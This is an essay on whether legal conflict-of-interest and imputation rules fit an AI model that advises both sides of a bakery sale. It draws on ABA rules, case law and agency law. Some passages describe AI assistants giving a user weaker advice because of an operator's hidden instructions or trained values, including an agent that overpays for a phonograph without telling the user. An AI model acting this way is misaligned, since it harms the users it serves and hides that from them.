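# Conflicts of Interest and Information Barriers When One AI Advises Many Clients

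## Conflicts of interest, confidences and how one AI serves many people

In the law of professional advice, an adviser has a conflict of interest when a duty to someone else or an interest of their own gets in the way of serving a client. Lawyers, accountants and bankers usually deal with a conflict by turning the work down, asking for informed consent (agreement by a client who knows the risks and the alternatives), or setting up an information barrier (measures that keep one client's information away from whoever is working for another). The professions developed these rules for human advisers. An AI assistant with millions of users will eventually advise both sides of the same deal, and it isn't obvious which of the rules would make sense for it.

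Suppose Ana is selling her bakery and will take no less than $400,000. Ben, her counterparty, will pay up to $450,000, and Cara is a rival bidder. All three consult the same AI assistant, and none of them has told the others their limits. Any price between $400,000 and $450,000 leaves both Ana and Ben better off than no sale, so they are haggling over $50,000, and every dollar of it that Ana gets comes from Ben. If Ben learns Ana's limit, he can offer $400,000 and refuse to go higher. If Ana learns Ben's, she can hold out for $450,000. Cara could also use Ben's limit, because she would know that he can't match a bid above $450,000.

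### Loyalty and confidentiality

Ana's $400,000 figure is a confidence, meaning information she gives an adviser for her own purposes. Under the duty of confidentiality, the adviser may neither reveal it nor use it against her. The duty of loyalty is to work for the client's side with judgment unaffected by anyone else's interests. An adviser can break either duty without breaking the other, but the two are easy to confuse because the worst betrayals break both.

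Suppose a human adviser works for both Ana and Ben and keeps their secrets. Ana asks what price to open with. An adviser who worked only for Ana might tell her to ask for $480,000, mention the other bidder, and let Ben wait a week. This adviser wants to keep Ben's business, and suggests $430,000 and a quick reply. The bakery sells for $415,000. The adviser never told Ben that Ana's minimum was $400,000, or told Ana that Ben's maximum was $450,000. But if a firmer line would have brought in $435,000, Ana is $20,000 poorer, and she has no way of finding out, since $415,000 is above her minimum and looks like a success. The reverse case, in which a loyal adviser reveals a secret, is more ordinary. An adviser who works only for Ana might accidentally leave her notes on a train, where Ben picks them up.

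Lawyers' rules directly address the risk that an adviser will soft-pedal. The Missouri Supreme Court's *Rule 4-1.7* (1985) governs conflicts between current clients in that state. One of its official comments describes a client who may reasonably fear that the lawyer will pursue the case "less effectively out of deference to the other client." The comment applies when a lawyer opposes a current client even in a wholly unrelated matter, where the lawyer may know nothing useful. In another comment, which is close to Ana's situation, a lawyer is asked to represent the seller of a business while already representing the buyer in an unrelated matter, and needs informed consent from both. This kind of conflict is called direct adversity, which means that acting for one client involves acting against the legal interests of another current client.

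Another kind of conflict, called material limitation, arises when duties to someone else create a significant risk that the adviser will serve a client less well. The Missouri Supreme Court's comments describe the harm as options the client never gets to consider, such as Ana's week of waiting. Under the comments, the need for disclosure and consent depends on how likely the interests are to diverge and whether the divergence would interfere with the lawyer's judgment, so a mere possibility of harm does not require them.

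The House of Lords distinguished the duties more sharply in *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (1998). The accountancy firm KPMG had put 168 people to work on Prince Jefri's private affairs, then agreed to help the Brunei Investment Agency trace money in an investigation partly directed against him. He was a former client by then, so the dispute was about his confidential information, and the court stopped the work because KPMG could not show that the information was safe. Lord Millett contrasted this with an adviser who acts for and against the same client at the same time. That adviser is barred because of the conflict itself, and the case digest *Conflicts of Duty with former Client* quotes the passage saying that the bar has "nothing to do with the confidentiality of client information." On this view, even a flawless information barrier would not let one partner act for Ana while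 another acts for Ben, though the consent of both clients could.

The duties also run for different lengths of time. The American Bar Association (ABA) notes in the introduction to its model rules for lawyers that most duties begin only once a client has asked for legal services and the lawyer has agreed to provide them. Confidentiality begins earlier, when the lawyer agrees to consider taking the client on, and continues after the work ends. The ABA's reason for confidentiality is that people are more likely to seek legal advice when they know that what they say will stay private. Ana's adviser can't do much for her without knowing her minimum, and she won't reveal it to someone who might pass it on.

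A breach of confidentiality is also easier to prove than a lapse in loyalty. The North Dakota Courts (2006), in comments on that state's rule for law firms, treat confidentiality as a question of access to information, so a court can ask who had access to which files and who took part in which discussions. Half-hearted work for a client leaves no such evidence, which is presumably a large part of why the rules protect loyalty by forbidding certain situations outright instead of inspecting the advice afterwards.

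The two duties can conflict. Suppose the adviser knows Ben's limit and Ana asks whether to accept $420,000. Telling her to hold out for more because Ben has it would use his confidence against him, but any answer that leaves out his limit would withhold from Ana the most valuable fact the adviser has. Ana and Ben could in principle agree to joint representation, where one adviser acts for both of them in the same matter, but that arrangement is also strictly restricted.

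### The Model Rules in brief

The main American statement of these duties is the ABA's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (1983). It is a template whose rules bind lawyers only in states that have adopted them. Most jurisdictions build on it, but states make their own changes. Nebraska, for example, extended the rule on former clients to paralegals, secretaries and messengers. Four of the rules matter most here.

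- Rule 1.6: a lawyer may not reveal information relating to a client's representation without informed consent or implied authority, apart from a short list of exceptions such as preventing a death, and must make reasonable efforts to stop leaks.
- Rule 1.7: under the ABA's *Rule 1.7*, a lawyer may not act where there is direct adversity or a significant risk of material limitation, unless the lawyer reasonably believes that every affected client will still get competent and diligent service, the law allows it, the clients are not bringing claims against each other in the same proceeding, and each gives informed consent, confirmed in writing.
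- Rule 1.9: a lawyer may not, without informed consent, act against a former client in the same or a substantially related matter, and may not turn that client's confidences against them later, as the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-501.9. Duties to former clients* also provides.
- Rule 1.10: under *Rule 1.10* (2023), one lawyer's conflict normally becomes the conflict of every lawyer in the firm, an effect called imputation.

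Rule 1.6 is about confidentiality and Rule 1.7 is mostly about loyalty. The other two rules involve both, which is one reason they are harder to apply to an AI.

None of this binds software, and the law on what an AI service owes its users is unsettled. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) observes that fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act in another person's interest, does not currently extend to conversational AI. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that developers do owe users loyalty, and that a conflict of interest breaches it even if it causes no harm. Any conclusion about Ana's assistant is therefore conditional on the service owing her what a lawyer would.

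### What Ana, Ben and Cara share

The word "same" in "the same AI assistant" covers several different things, and they need pulling apart.

The model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the model behaves. The company that trains the model or runs it for others is the provider. It loads copies of the weights onto many servers, and any copy can answer any user. Ana often reaches the model through an operator, a business that builds a product on the provider's model and sets its instructions. A company with an app for people buying and selling small businesses would be an operator. Sometimes one company is both the provider and the operator.

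When Ana types that she will take no less than $400,000, the service assembles a text from the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, her new message, and perhaps some stored notes about her. A server runs this text through the weights and produces a reply a piece at a time. Ana's figure is in the text, but the weights don't change, so they contain no record of it. If she comes back an hour later with another question, the service has to supply the text again, or a saved computation made from it. One running conversation or task, with its own instructions and text, is called a session. The same server may process Ben's message in the same fraction of a second, but as part of a different session.

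Persistent memory is an optional feature that carries stored notes or records from one session to a later one. If it is switched on, the assistant can already have Ana's minimum price when she starts a new conversation next week; otherwise, she has to repeat it.

| Part of the service | Do Ana, Ben and Cara share it? | How Ana's figure could reach Ben through it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, if they use the same version of the model | Not during the conversation; possibly later, if the provider trains a model on her session and the model reproduces it |
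| Session | No | A fault that mixes up sessions, or a person who passes on the transcript |
| Operator's instructions | Yes, if they use the same product | The operator writes them in advance, so they normally contain nothing of Ana's |
| Provider's servers | Usually | A fault in the software that keeps requests apart, or logs that the wrong people can read |
| Persistent memory | Not with separate accounts and separate stores | A common account, or an operator that keeps all its users' notes in one store |

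Ana's confidences are normally held in her session and her stored notes, neither of which she shares with Ben. Her text also passes through servers that they do share. By design, both clients use the same model weights, and often the same operator instructions, which shape how the assistant advises them. Ana's secrets are therefore normally fairly well separated from Ben, but the same habits of judgment shape the advice they both receive.

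This matters because an adviser can keep every secret and still give a client weaker advice than it should. If training has left the model with a tendency to recommend quick compromise, it may suggest $430,000 to Ana, as the human adviser did, even though no information has passed between clients. The human adviser went easy on Ben to keep his business, but Ana's session normally contains nothing to show that Ben is also a user, and it collects no fee from him. Whether this difference removes the loyalty problem or only changes its form depends on whether a shared model counts as one adviser or many, which is itself a hard question.

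The operator is a more familiar source of conflict. Riedl and Desai, in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), point out that a company deploying an AI agent can give it secret instructions that conflict with what the user wants. They argue that this violates the duty of loyalty in agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. One of their examples, from OpenAI's published specification for its models, is an assistant that declines to give a user information about a competitor's product. In the bakery sale, suppose the app's operator earns a commission on every completed deal and instructs the assistant to encourage sellers to accept early offers. Ana would get worse advice even though her $400,000 figure stayed confidential, and this could happen even if Ben weren't a user. The closest parallel in Rule 1.7 is the limitation that arises from a lawyer's personal interest.

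With the parts divided like this, it's also unclear who would owe Ana the duties. The operator wrote the instructions, and the provider controls the weights and quite possibly the servers. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the European Union's AI Act allocates obligations among companies that provide models, companies that provide systems built on them, and companies that deploy those systems. It argues that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human oversight, widen the existing gaps in what these companies know about each other. The operator of a bakery-sale app may not know exactly how long the provider keeps Ana's text, and the provider may never have looked at the operator's instructions to the assistant about sellers.

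No one is likely to notice that Ana and Ben are on opposite sides. A lawyer is supposed to check. Under the Missouri Supreme Court's comments, lawyers should adopt reasonable procedures for identifying the people and issues in each matter, and they aren't excused for missing a conflict because they had no such procedures. The ABA's Rule 1.6 has a narrow exception that lets lawyers reveal limited client information to detect conflicts when a lawyer changes jobs or a firm changes hands. An AI service that keeps its sessions strictly separate helps protect Ana's confidences, but the separation also prevents her session from being compared with Ben's. To catch the conflict, the provider or the operator would have to search confidential text across sessions for people dealing with the same bakery.

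## How one lawyer's conflict becomes the whole firm's

Suppose Ana hires Dana, a lawyer at a large firm, to handle the sale of the bakery. Ben then calls the same firm's office across town and reaches Eli, who has never met Ana or opened her file. If Eli practiced alone, he could represent Ben. But because the law treats Dana's conflict as his, he has to turn Ben away unless both Ben and Ana consent.

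That result comes from paragraph (a) of the ABA's *Rule 1.10*, which a lawyer would apply in four steps:

1. Find a lawyer whom the conflict rules would stop even if she practiced alone. Here it is Dana, since Rule 1.7 forbids her to act for Ben against Ana, a current client. If Ana were a former client, the test would come from Rule 1.9.
2. Ask whether the other lawyers are "associated in a firm" with her. Eli is.
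3. Apply the bar to all of them. None of Dana's colleagues may knowingly represent Ben. Ohio goes further: according to OBLIC's *Prof. Cond. R. 1.10 Imputation of Conflicts of Interest* (2025), a summary from an insurer of Ohio lawyers, the rule there also catches a lawyer who reasonably should have known.
4. Check the exceptions. The bar may lift if the conflict is a purely personal one, if the lawyer brought it from a previous firm and the new firm screens her off, or if the affected clients waive it under the conditions of Rule 1.7.

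At no step does anyone ask whether Eli knows Ana's minimum price, or whether he would really go easy on her.

### Why colleagues share a conflict

The official comment, as it appears in Kansas Courts' *Rule 1.10 Imputation of Conflicts of Interest*, presents two justifications for this as alternatives. It treats a firm either as "essentially one lawyer" where loyalty is concerned, or as a group in which each lawyer is vicariously bound by the loyalty that every colleague owes. Both premises lead to the same result for Dana and Eli, but they raise different questions. The first requires an explanation of what makes hundreds of people a single adviser, while the second keeps the lawyers separate and requires an explanation of why a duty Dana took on should bind Eli, who never agreed to it.

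One lawyer's conflict extends to the whole firm mainly because colleagues can usually see each other's files and share the firm's income, and because clients who hire a firm expect everyone in it to be on their side.

Under the North Dakota Courts' access test, which is mainly for lawyers who change firms, a court should infer that a lawyer with general access to a firm's files and discussions knows about every client. A lawyer with access to information about only a few clients presumably knows only about those few, unless there is evidence to the contrary. By this reasoning, Eli could act for Ben if he showed that Ana's file was closed to him. Under Rule 1.10(a) he can't, even if he shows this, so protecting confidences can't be the whole reason for the rule.

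Partners normally split a firm's profits, so Dana would earn something from Ben's fees and Eli already earns something from Ana's. Each has a reason to keep the other's client happy, the same pressure that led the human adviser in the bakery example to suggest $430,000. This reason isn't in the comment, but the exceptions account for it. When a firm screens off a newly arrived lawyer, that lawyer isn't allowed any part of the fee from the matter. Locking the files would arguably be enough if leaks were the only worry, although a lawyer with a stake in the fee also has more reason to leak.

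Clients' trust in loyalty is harder to define. Ana probably thinks she hired the firm, so a letter from the same firm on Ben's behalf would look like a betrayal even if Eli knew nothing and earned nothing extra. Loyalty between colleagues can also spread a conflict. The comment gives the example of a lawyer at the firm who owns the opposing party. His conflict extends to the firm's other lawyers if they would hold back out of loyalty to him.

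The personal-interest exception covers cases that raise none of these concerns. The comment's example is a lawyer whose strong political beliefs would prevent her from representing a client effectively. If she does no work on the case and her beliefs won't limit the other lawyers' work, the firm can represent the client. North Dakota's rule adds that an interest isn't personal if it comes from representing another client or from a fiduciary duty to someone else. Dana therefore can't treat her duty to Ana as a personal interest and pass Ben to Eli.

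The three reasons lead to three questions about any group of advisers. Can one adviser access what another's client said? Does one adviser gain from what another's client pays? Could a client reasonably doubt that an adviser will push hard against a colleague's client? The answers may differ, and they help determine whether an AI model serving both Ana and Ben is one adviser or many.

### What counts as a firm

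The comment defines a firm to include partnerships, professional corporations, sole practitioners, legal services organizations and the legal departments of companies, but notes that whether two lawyers form a firm can depend on the facts. The word "associated" doesn't help much, because the Model Rules never define it. Spahn (2022), in *ABA Model Rules General Notes*, spends more than thirty pages on the Rules' inconsistent use of the word.

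Under the ABA's comments to Rule 1.0, which defines the rules' terms, whether lawyers count as a firm in borderline cases depends partly on how they behave. Two lawyers who share office space and occasionally help each other ordinarily aren't a firm. They become one if they present themselves to the public as a firm or act like one, and access to each other's client information is also relevant. A legal aid organization may be one firm or several, depending on its structure. The answer can also depend on the purpose of the rule in question. The same group could be one firm under the rule against representing both sides of a lawsuit, but not under the rule that attributes one lawyer's information to another.

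States can also use definitions to settle whether the rule applies. For example, the Maine Supreme Judicial Court's *Me. R. Prof. Cond. 1.10* excludes government agencies from its definition of "firm."

### Lawyers who leave and clients who never sign

Now suppose Dana leaves and takes Ana with her as a client. Rule 1.10(a) covers only lawyers who currently work together, so paragraph (b) applies instead. Dana's old firm may represent Ben against Ana unless two conditions are met: the matter is the same as Dana's or substantially related to it, and someone still at the firm has confidential information material to it. The bakery sale is the same matter, so the answer depends on whether anyone still there has such information. Eli can represent Ben if Dana worked alone and took the only file, but not if a junior colleague who helped her remembers the $400,000. In North Dakota the firm would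 have the burden of proof.

Dana and Eli stopped sharing profits when Dana left the firm, so Eli no longer has much reason to go easy on Dana's client, Ana. But the firm may still have Ana's information, and paragraph (b) protects her only to the extent that it does.

Rule 1.18 covers people who consult a lawyer but never hire one. Suppose Ben had talked to Eli before Ana came to the firm, mentioned his $450,000 limit, but not hired him. As Business Law Today explains, Eli generally may not use or reveal what he learned, even if it couldn't hurt Ben. He also can't represent Ana in the sale if the information could be "significantly harmful" to Ben, as his limit could be. In that case, Dana and everyone else at the firm are disqualified too. Large firms are especially exposed. The Law for Lawyers Today describes different lawyers at a firm taking first calls from opposing parties to the same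 event, which may leave the whole firm unable to represent any of them.

The firm can avoid disqualification if both Ana and Ben consent, which is unlikely. Otherwise, Eli must have taken reasonable measures to avoid hearing more harmful information than he needed to decide whether to represent Ben. He must also stay out of the matter and receive no part of the fee, and the firm must promptly notify Ben in writing. ABA Formal Opinion 510 (2024) is meant to clarify which measures are reasonable, and the law professor Bernabe (2024) reproduces its official summary.

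Under the opinion, a lawyer may ask enough to check for conflicts, judge whether he is competent to do the work, and rule out a frivolous claim or a fraud. He may also ask about business matters, such as how long the work would take and how likely he is to get paid. Once he knows enough to decide whether to take the work, he should stop. Questions meant to impress the caller go too far. The opinion cites lawyers who pitched for work without limiting their questions, later moved to another firm, and got that firm disqualified. It suggests that the lawyer start by telling callers he hasn't agreed to represent them and asking them to share only what he needs to decide.

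Minnesota Lawyer's *Quandaries & Quagmires* (2024) points out that if a lawyer skips these precautions, the conflict spreads to the firm even if he happened to hear no more than necessary. Business Law Today says the advice has an "Alice in Wonderland" quality, because a lawyer often needs the details of a deal to decide whether to take it on.

### The public defenders of Cook County

In Cook County, Illinois, prosecutors charged Salimah Cole and five other people in connection with a killing and kidnapping in September 2015. A judge appointed the county public defender, Amy Campanelli, whose office represents defendants who can't afford a lawyer. Campanelli refused because her office already represented the other five. She asked the judge to hold her in "friendly contempt" so she could appeal, and the judge fined her $250 a day.

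Campanelli argued that her office was a firm under Rule 1.10 and that she was the lawyer for every client it served, with a right to know every fact and strategy in every case. The Illinois Supreme Court's *People v. Cole* (2017) rejected this argument, partly because of precedent. The court had held in 1979 that a public defender's office isn't subject to the rule for firms. It later adopted Rule 1.10 without saying otherwise, and it presumed that it had done so knowing its own case law.

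In earlier decisions the court had found that an assistant defender's loyalty to the office isn't strong enough for a colleague's conflict to be imputed to that lawyer, and in *Cole* it relied on these lawyers' "adversary tendency" as sufficient protection. The *Cole* court said explicitly that the 1979 decision was not based on a shortage of good lawyers, although the 1979 court had worried that a blanket rule would leave defendants with inexperienced private counsel.

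Illinois judges therefore decide case by case whether particular defenders are too close, considering whether they were trial partners, whether one supervised the other, and how the office's size and structure affected supervision. Campanelli's office had about 518 lawyers. The lawyers she had assigned to four of the codefendants came from different divisions and had different supervisors, although those supervisors might report to the same deputy director. To show a conflict, she had offered only the general risk that codefendants will turn on each other. The court upheld her appointment but vacated the contempt finding. An office can still withdraw under the case-by-case test. The trial judge had let Campanelli's office stop representing two codefendants whom prosecutors had charged with intimidating a third.

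Of the three reasons for imputation, shared profit is absent here, since Illinois law has public defenders act without a fee. The court thought loyalty among colleagues was too weak to matter. It paid less attention to confidences. If Campanelli could read every file, the ordinary inference about general access would favor imputation, at least to her. The court replied that her supervisory authority doesn't override each assistant's loyalty to the client, but this doesn't quite answer the concern about a supervisor who actually reads two codefendants' files.

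Bernabe had assumed that Campanelli's office would count as a firm, and so expected her to win. *People v. Cole*, a brief from NACDL, an association of criminal defense lawyers, objected that the approach gives people who can't pay for a lawyer weaker protection from conflicts than people who can.

### What an agent knows

Agency law has its own doctrine for imputing knowledge. Section 5.03 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, treats a principal (the person an agent acts for) as knowing anything material to the agent's duties that the agent knows or has reason to know. A decision reported by the American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatement, calls the general principle "axiomatic."

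*When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (DeMott, 2003) gives the example of an art collector whose agent buys land for her museum. The agent learns that a third person holds an unrecorded lien on the land but keeps quiet because he'll lose his commission if the collector backs out. She takes the land subject to the lien, as if she had known about it herself.

The traditional explanations resemble the two premises about law firms. Oliver Wendell Holmes grounded agency law in the idea that principal and agent are one person. Joseph Story thought the law presumes that agents tell their principals whatever they have a duty to disclose. DeMott finds both incomplete. If principal and agent were simply one person, the principal's knowledge would also pass to the agent, and it doesn't. She allows that a looser kind of identity might work, as when a player's basket counts for the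 team but the team's baskets don't count for every player. And if the rule rested on presumed reporting, a principal could avoid it by proving that her agent kept quiet, but the law doesn't allow that.

DeMott herself explains imputation in terms of incentives. Principals choose, instruct and pay their agents, so without imputation they could arrange never to hear bad news. She thinks this applies at least as strongly to organizations, which could otherwise leave awkward facts with employees who never deal with the people affected.

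The adverse-interest exception, in section 5.04, covers agents who act against their principals. *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement* (Loewenstein, 2013) describes it as limited to conduct "entirely adverse" to the principal, so mixed motives aren't enough. The law still treats the collector as knowing about the lien if her agent hid it to save his commission, but not if the seller bribed him to hide it. Even then, under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.13 Adverse Interest Exception*, a principal may be liable to someone who dealt with the agent in good faith, or if she knowingly benefited from what the agent did.

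American courts mostly don't care where an agent learned a fact. DeMott quotes the older Restatement's view that "the mind of the agent cannot be divided into compartments." Courts do make allowances for facts the agent has forgotten and, more importantly, for confidences. A lawyer's knowledge doesn't pass to a client if telling that client would breach a duty to someone else. If Dana somehow acted for both Ana and Ben, agency law wouldn't treat Ana as knowing Ben's limit.

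A duty of confidence blocks imputation in agency law but is one of the reasons for it under Rule 1.10. The two doctrines are consistent because they protect different people. Agency law protects outsiders from principals who hide behind their agents, while Rule 1.10 protects clients from their own advisers. An adviser can therefore "know" something for one purpose and not for another, much as the definition of a firm can vary by purpose.

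### Firms with thousands of lawyers

The largest law firms have thousands of lawyers in many countries, so it's a stretch to treat a patent litigator in Delaware and a contracts lawyer in Paris as essentially one lawyer. In a firm that size, somebody will often be working for the company that a new client wants to sue. English rules are more relaxed. According to a comment that Bernabe reproduced in 2012, they allow a firm to act against an existing client in an unrelated matter.

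In 2009 a federal judge in Delaware similarly let a firm's American lawyers oppose the drug company Wyeth in a patent case while its European lawyers worked for Wyeth on an unrelated matter, with a screen between them and over Wyeth's objection. This is well outside the usual exceptions. For example, an ethics opinion listed in the Illinois State Bar Association's *Read Illinois Rule of Professional Conduct 1.10 Imputation of Conflicts of Interest* accepts screens for lawyers who join a firm but not between existing colleagues. By Bernabe's account, the judge conceded that the firm was "technically" breaking the rules but blamed Wyeth's confusing billing practices and cited globalization. Bernabe answers that the conduct either broke the rules or didn't, and asks what is left of loyalty when a firm opposes its own client against that client's wishes.

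Bernabe is much more sympathetic to relaxing the rules about what lawyers are presumed to know. In 2009, a federal appeals court considered whether to presume conclusively that a lawyer who changes firms brings her old firm's secrets with her. Bernabe thought a conclusive presumption would be terrible for lawyers looking for work, and for firms that would lose clients over secrets the new lawyer could prove she had never heard. The court held that a lawyer may rebut the presumption.

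Part of the case for a strict rule is practical. When California's bar proposed in 2010 to judge screens case by case, Bernabe expected more litigation, inconsistent results and less guidance, though he granted that it would be more flexible. DeMott similarly argues that an invariable rule for imputing knowledge will seem unfair to some careful principals but is simpler to apply than one based on fault.

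Size also weakens some reasons for imputation more than others. A lawyer in Paris is unlikely to stumble on a file in Delaware, and the firm can restrict access to it. But if the partners share profits worldwide, they still earn from both clients, and they have reason to placate a client that pays enough, even if its lawyers work in another office. The *Cole* court counted the size of Campanelli's office in favor of letting its lawyers represent codefendants, but those lawyers had no profits to share.

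## Whether one shared model is one adviser or many

Dana and Eli are two people, and the legal question is whether to treat them as one. With an AI service, it isn't obvious what to count as an adviser. Suppose Ana and Ben both use an app for buying and selling small businesses, while Cara, the rival bidder, uses a general chatbot. Both products run on the same company's model. The adviser with the conflict could be the model's weights, the session, the operator's product or the provider.

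Who shares an adviser depends on what counts as the adviser. If it is the model's weights, all three people share one. If it is the session, each has their own. If it is the product, Ana and Ben share an adviser and Cara has a different one. If it is the provider, all three share one again, but people can share a provider without sharing weights. For example, the provider could move only Cara's chatbot to a newer model. People could also share weights without sharing a provider, if two unrelated companies each ran a copy of a model whose weights anyone can download.

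### Testing the four candidates

Lawyers in a firm share conflicts of interest because they can usually see each other's files, they split the income, and they may hold back when opposing a colleague's client. The same three criteria apply to an AI service.

The weights don't resemble a firm much in files or income, because they hold no record of Ana's $400,000 during the sale and earn no fees. They do give every session the same dispositions, or habits of judgment, on matters such as how high to open and how soon to concede. These dispositions differ from a lawyer's reluctance to hurt a colleague's client. Eli would go easy on Ana because she is Dana's client, but a model inclined to compromise early would advise Ana to do so whether Ben used the same model, another model or a human lawyer.

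The session looks like a separate adviser on every test. It contains Ana's figure and normally nothing of Ben's, it receives no money, and it has no colleague to protect. But it can't do much else that the law expects of an adviser. It owns nothing, so Ana couldn't recover her lost $20,000 from it, and it can't check for conflicts because it has no access to other sessions. Somebody else would have to be responsible for its advice.

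The operator's product is the closest match to a law firm. The operator writes one set of instructions for Ana and Ben, charges them both, and may keep records of both conversations. Ana probably thinks she hired the app. It has one name and one price list, and lawyers who present themselves to the public that way can count as a firm.

The provider also earns money from all the clients, directly or through operators, and text from both sides passes through its servers. It can also retrain the model and so change the advice in every session at once. But if the provider counts as a firm, its clients include a large share of the people who might ever be in dispute. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes Aguirre and colleagues as saying that one trained system can have any number of duplicates and one platform can deal with billions of people. Rule 1.10(a) would be unworkable at that scale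 if it applied whether or not anyone knew of the conflict, but it only forbids lawyers to act knowingly, and the provider normally doesn't know. Ohio's stricter version would be harder on the provider, because the provider could in principle find out.

The table gives the results for Ana and Ben, assuming that they have separate accounts with the app.

| Candidate | Access to both clients' confidences | Gain from both clients | Reason to doubt its loyalty | One adviser or two? |
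|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No, unless the provider later trains on their sessions | No | Some: both clients get advice with the same tendencies | One in judgment, but not in knowledge or income |
| Session | No, barring a fault or a common memory store | No | Little | Two |
| Operator's product | Possibly, through logs and stored notes | Yes | Yes: one set of instructions steers both clients' advice | One |
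| Provider | Possibly, through its servers | Yes | Yes: it can retrain the model, though it rarely knows about the sale | One |

People who disagree about whether a shared model is one adviser or many may therefore just be looking at different rows.

### The case for many

The engineering argument for treating one shared model as many advisers is that software keeps things apart unless someone connects them. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, point out that programs can't read each other's memory, even on the same computer. One program can get information from another only if a programmer provides an interface, known as an API, which specifies the format of the information sent and returned. The app on Ana's phone reaches the model this way, and the exchange gives Ben's phone no way to retrieve her text. Desai and Riedl think such controls are arguably stronger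 than the law's ways of disciplining a human agent, who can always decide to talk.

Their example of separation is a word processor and a web browser on one computer, but the argument is weaker for Ana and Ben. As they note, a model needs other software to run it. Ana's and Ben's messages may both go through the same program, and separation between programs wouldn't keep those messages apart. The sessions also stay separate only if nobody links them. An assistant that can call APIs to read a shared calendar or post in a shared deal room has a route between clients that a plain chatbot lacks.

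A better argument, I'd suggest to any skeptic, is missing from the engineering altogether.

Human advisers often share dispositions without sharing conflicts. If Dana and a lawyer at a rival firm both concede too early because they learned negotiation from the same professor, nobody would object to their representing opposing sides. Law schools and bar exams standardize lawyers' judgment on purpose, and similar judgment has never been the basis for imputing one lawyer's conflicts to another.

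Copies of the same model can also behave differently. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market with AI traders and found that opening offers could vary wildly between runs, so they set the first round's offers themselves. Two sessions with the same weights and nearly the same instructions can evidently open a negotiation with quite different offers.

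### The case for one

The case for counting a shared model as one adviser is mostly that one provider controls its judgment. Desai and Riedl describe two stages of training. The model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Then people rate its responses, another program learns to predict the ratings, and developers use those predictions to make some kinds of response more likely. Any resulting change applies to both Ana and Ben. If a managing partner urges 500 lawyers to settle more cases, some of them will ignore the memo, whereas a provider that retrains its model toward settlement affects every session that runs on it.

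One of their examples shows how a trained tendency can cost a client money. A user asks an AI agent to buy a phonograph for under $450. One vendor sells a model for $300, but the agent buys the identical model from another vendor for $350 because that vendor has committed to ending animal cruelty, which fits the values in the agent's training. The user stays within budget and may never find out about the cheaper offer.

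In the bakery sale, a tendency like this could favor one side. Suppose training had left the model with a mild preference for keeping small shops in local hands, and Ben is local. Ana would get softer advice about Ben's offer, while Ben's advice wouldn't suffer. A habit of early compromise is less worrying for loyalty, because Ben's session has it too and the effects might roughly cancel out. A tendency that favors one side looks much more like a conflict of interest, even if nobody intended it.

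The provider's income also depends on both users being content enough to keep paying, which is the same reason the human adviser had for suggesting $430,000. But that financial interest can affect Ana's session only through training or the operator's instructions, whereas Eli already knows which clients pay the firm. Training on people's ratings is one plausible route, since users may rate a negotiation that ends pleasantly higher than one that ends at a better price.

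Sharing weights also lets Ben do something he couldn't do at a law firm. He can open another session, pretend to be the seller, and compare the opening prices the assistant recommends for a $400,000 minimum and a $430,000 minimum. If they differ, he can infer something about Ana's limit from her actual opening price, even though her figure never left her session. The results would be noisy because replies vary so much. Ben could also try this with any public model he suspected Ana of using, whether or not he took its advice himself. The tactic is therefore a reason for Ana to be careful with a widely available model, but it doesn't show that she and Ben have the same adviser.

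### Whether a model is like a research database

Opposing law firms routinely search the same commercial case databases, and no one expects the database company to serve only one side. If an AI model is a tool of that kind, Ana and Ben can share one without worrying about a conflict of interest.

Unlike the assistant, a database supplies material and leaves the judgment to a lawyer. Ana's lawyer finds ten cases about commercial leases, decides which of them matter, and tells her what to do. The assistant tells her directly to ask for $430,000, and she may have nobody else to ask. But making judgments isn't enough to make the assistant relevantly different from a database. Two chess players can prepare for their game with the same program, which judges moves, and neither has reason to complain, because the program searches for the best move for whichever side the user is playing. They would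 have reason to complain if it suggested slightly worse moves to one of them, or if its maker had bet on the match.

Unlike chess, selling a bakery has no fixed goal. Ana's adviser has to find out whether she cares most about the price, a quick sale or her employees' jobs. To get useful advice, she has to disclose things she would never type into a case database, such as the lowest price she would accept. She also can't easily check the advice. This dependence is a large part of why the law is stricter with advisers than with publishers, and it's also why the comparison with a database fails.

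Kolt draws the line elsewhere, treating ordinary language models as tools because a person decides whether to use one, which one, and for what narrow task. Kolt calls AI agents "not mere tools, but actors." An assistant that sends offers to Ben on Ana's behalf would be an actor, while one that only recommends a price would be a tool. That may be the right line for deciding who is responsible for a contract, but it's less helpful for conflicts of interest, since a bad recommendation could cost Ana as much as a bad offer.

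### What agency law makes of software

Most of the legal debate has been about whether software can be an agent at all. A comment in the Restatement (Third) of Agency states that it cannot, because computer programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them." Kolt calls this the apparent consensus, but notes that "at present" leaves room for change and that the comment cites only one article in support. Other scholars had disagreed, including Fischer, who argued in 1997 that if a principal uses a computer in the same way as a human agent, the law should treat it in the same way. Bellia replied, in effect, that the result would not be recognizable as a relationship between principal and agent, and Bayern thinks that agency law needlessly complicates how the law responds when algorithms behave unexpectedly.

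Kolt mentions a possible compromise, which is that the case for applying agency law gets stronger as the software becomes more autonomous. Chesterman thinks the case gets weaker. A principal isn't liable for what an agent does beyond its authority, so agency law would free the user from liability just when the software is hardest to control.

Desai and Riedl side with the Restatement because agency requires consent from both sides, and software can't consent. Agency law also relies on the agent's fear of penalties, which software doesn't have. They would use agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent, and they worry about what companies will do if courts go further. When Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, but Desai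 and Riedl expect companies to seek more of this kind of protection from liability as people attribute more independence to software.

A provider that called each session an independent adviser would similarly keep the fees while leaving the duties with something that can't pay damages. It is therefore much safer to treat the sessions as many advisers when deciding where information goes than when deciding who is responsible.

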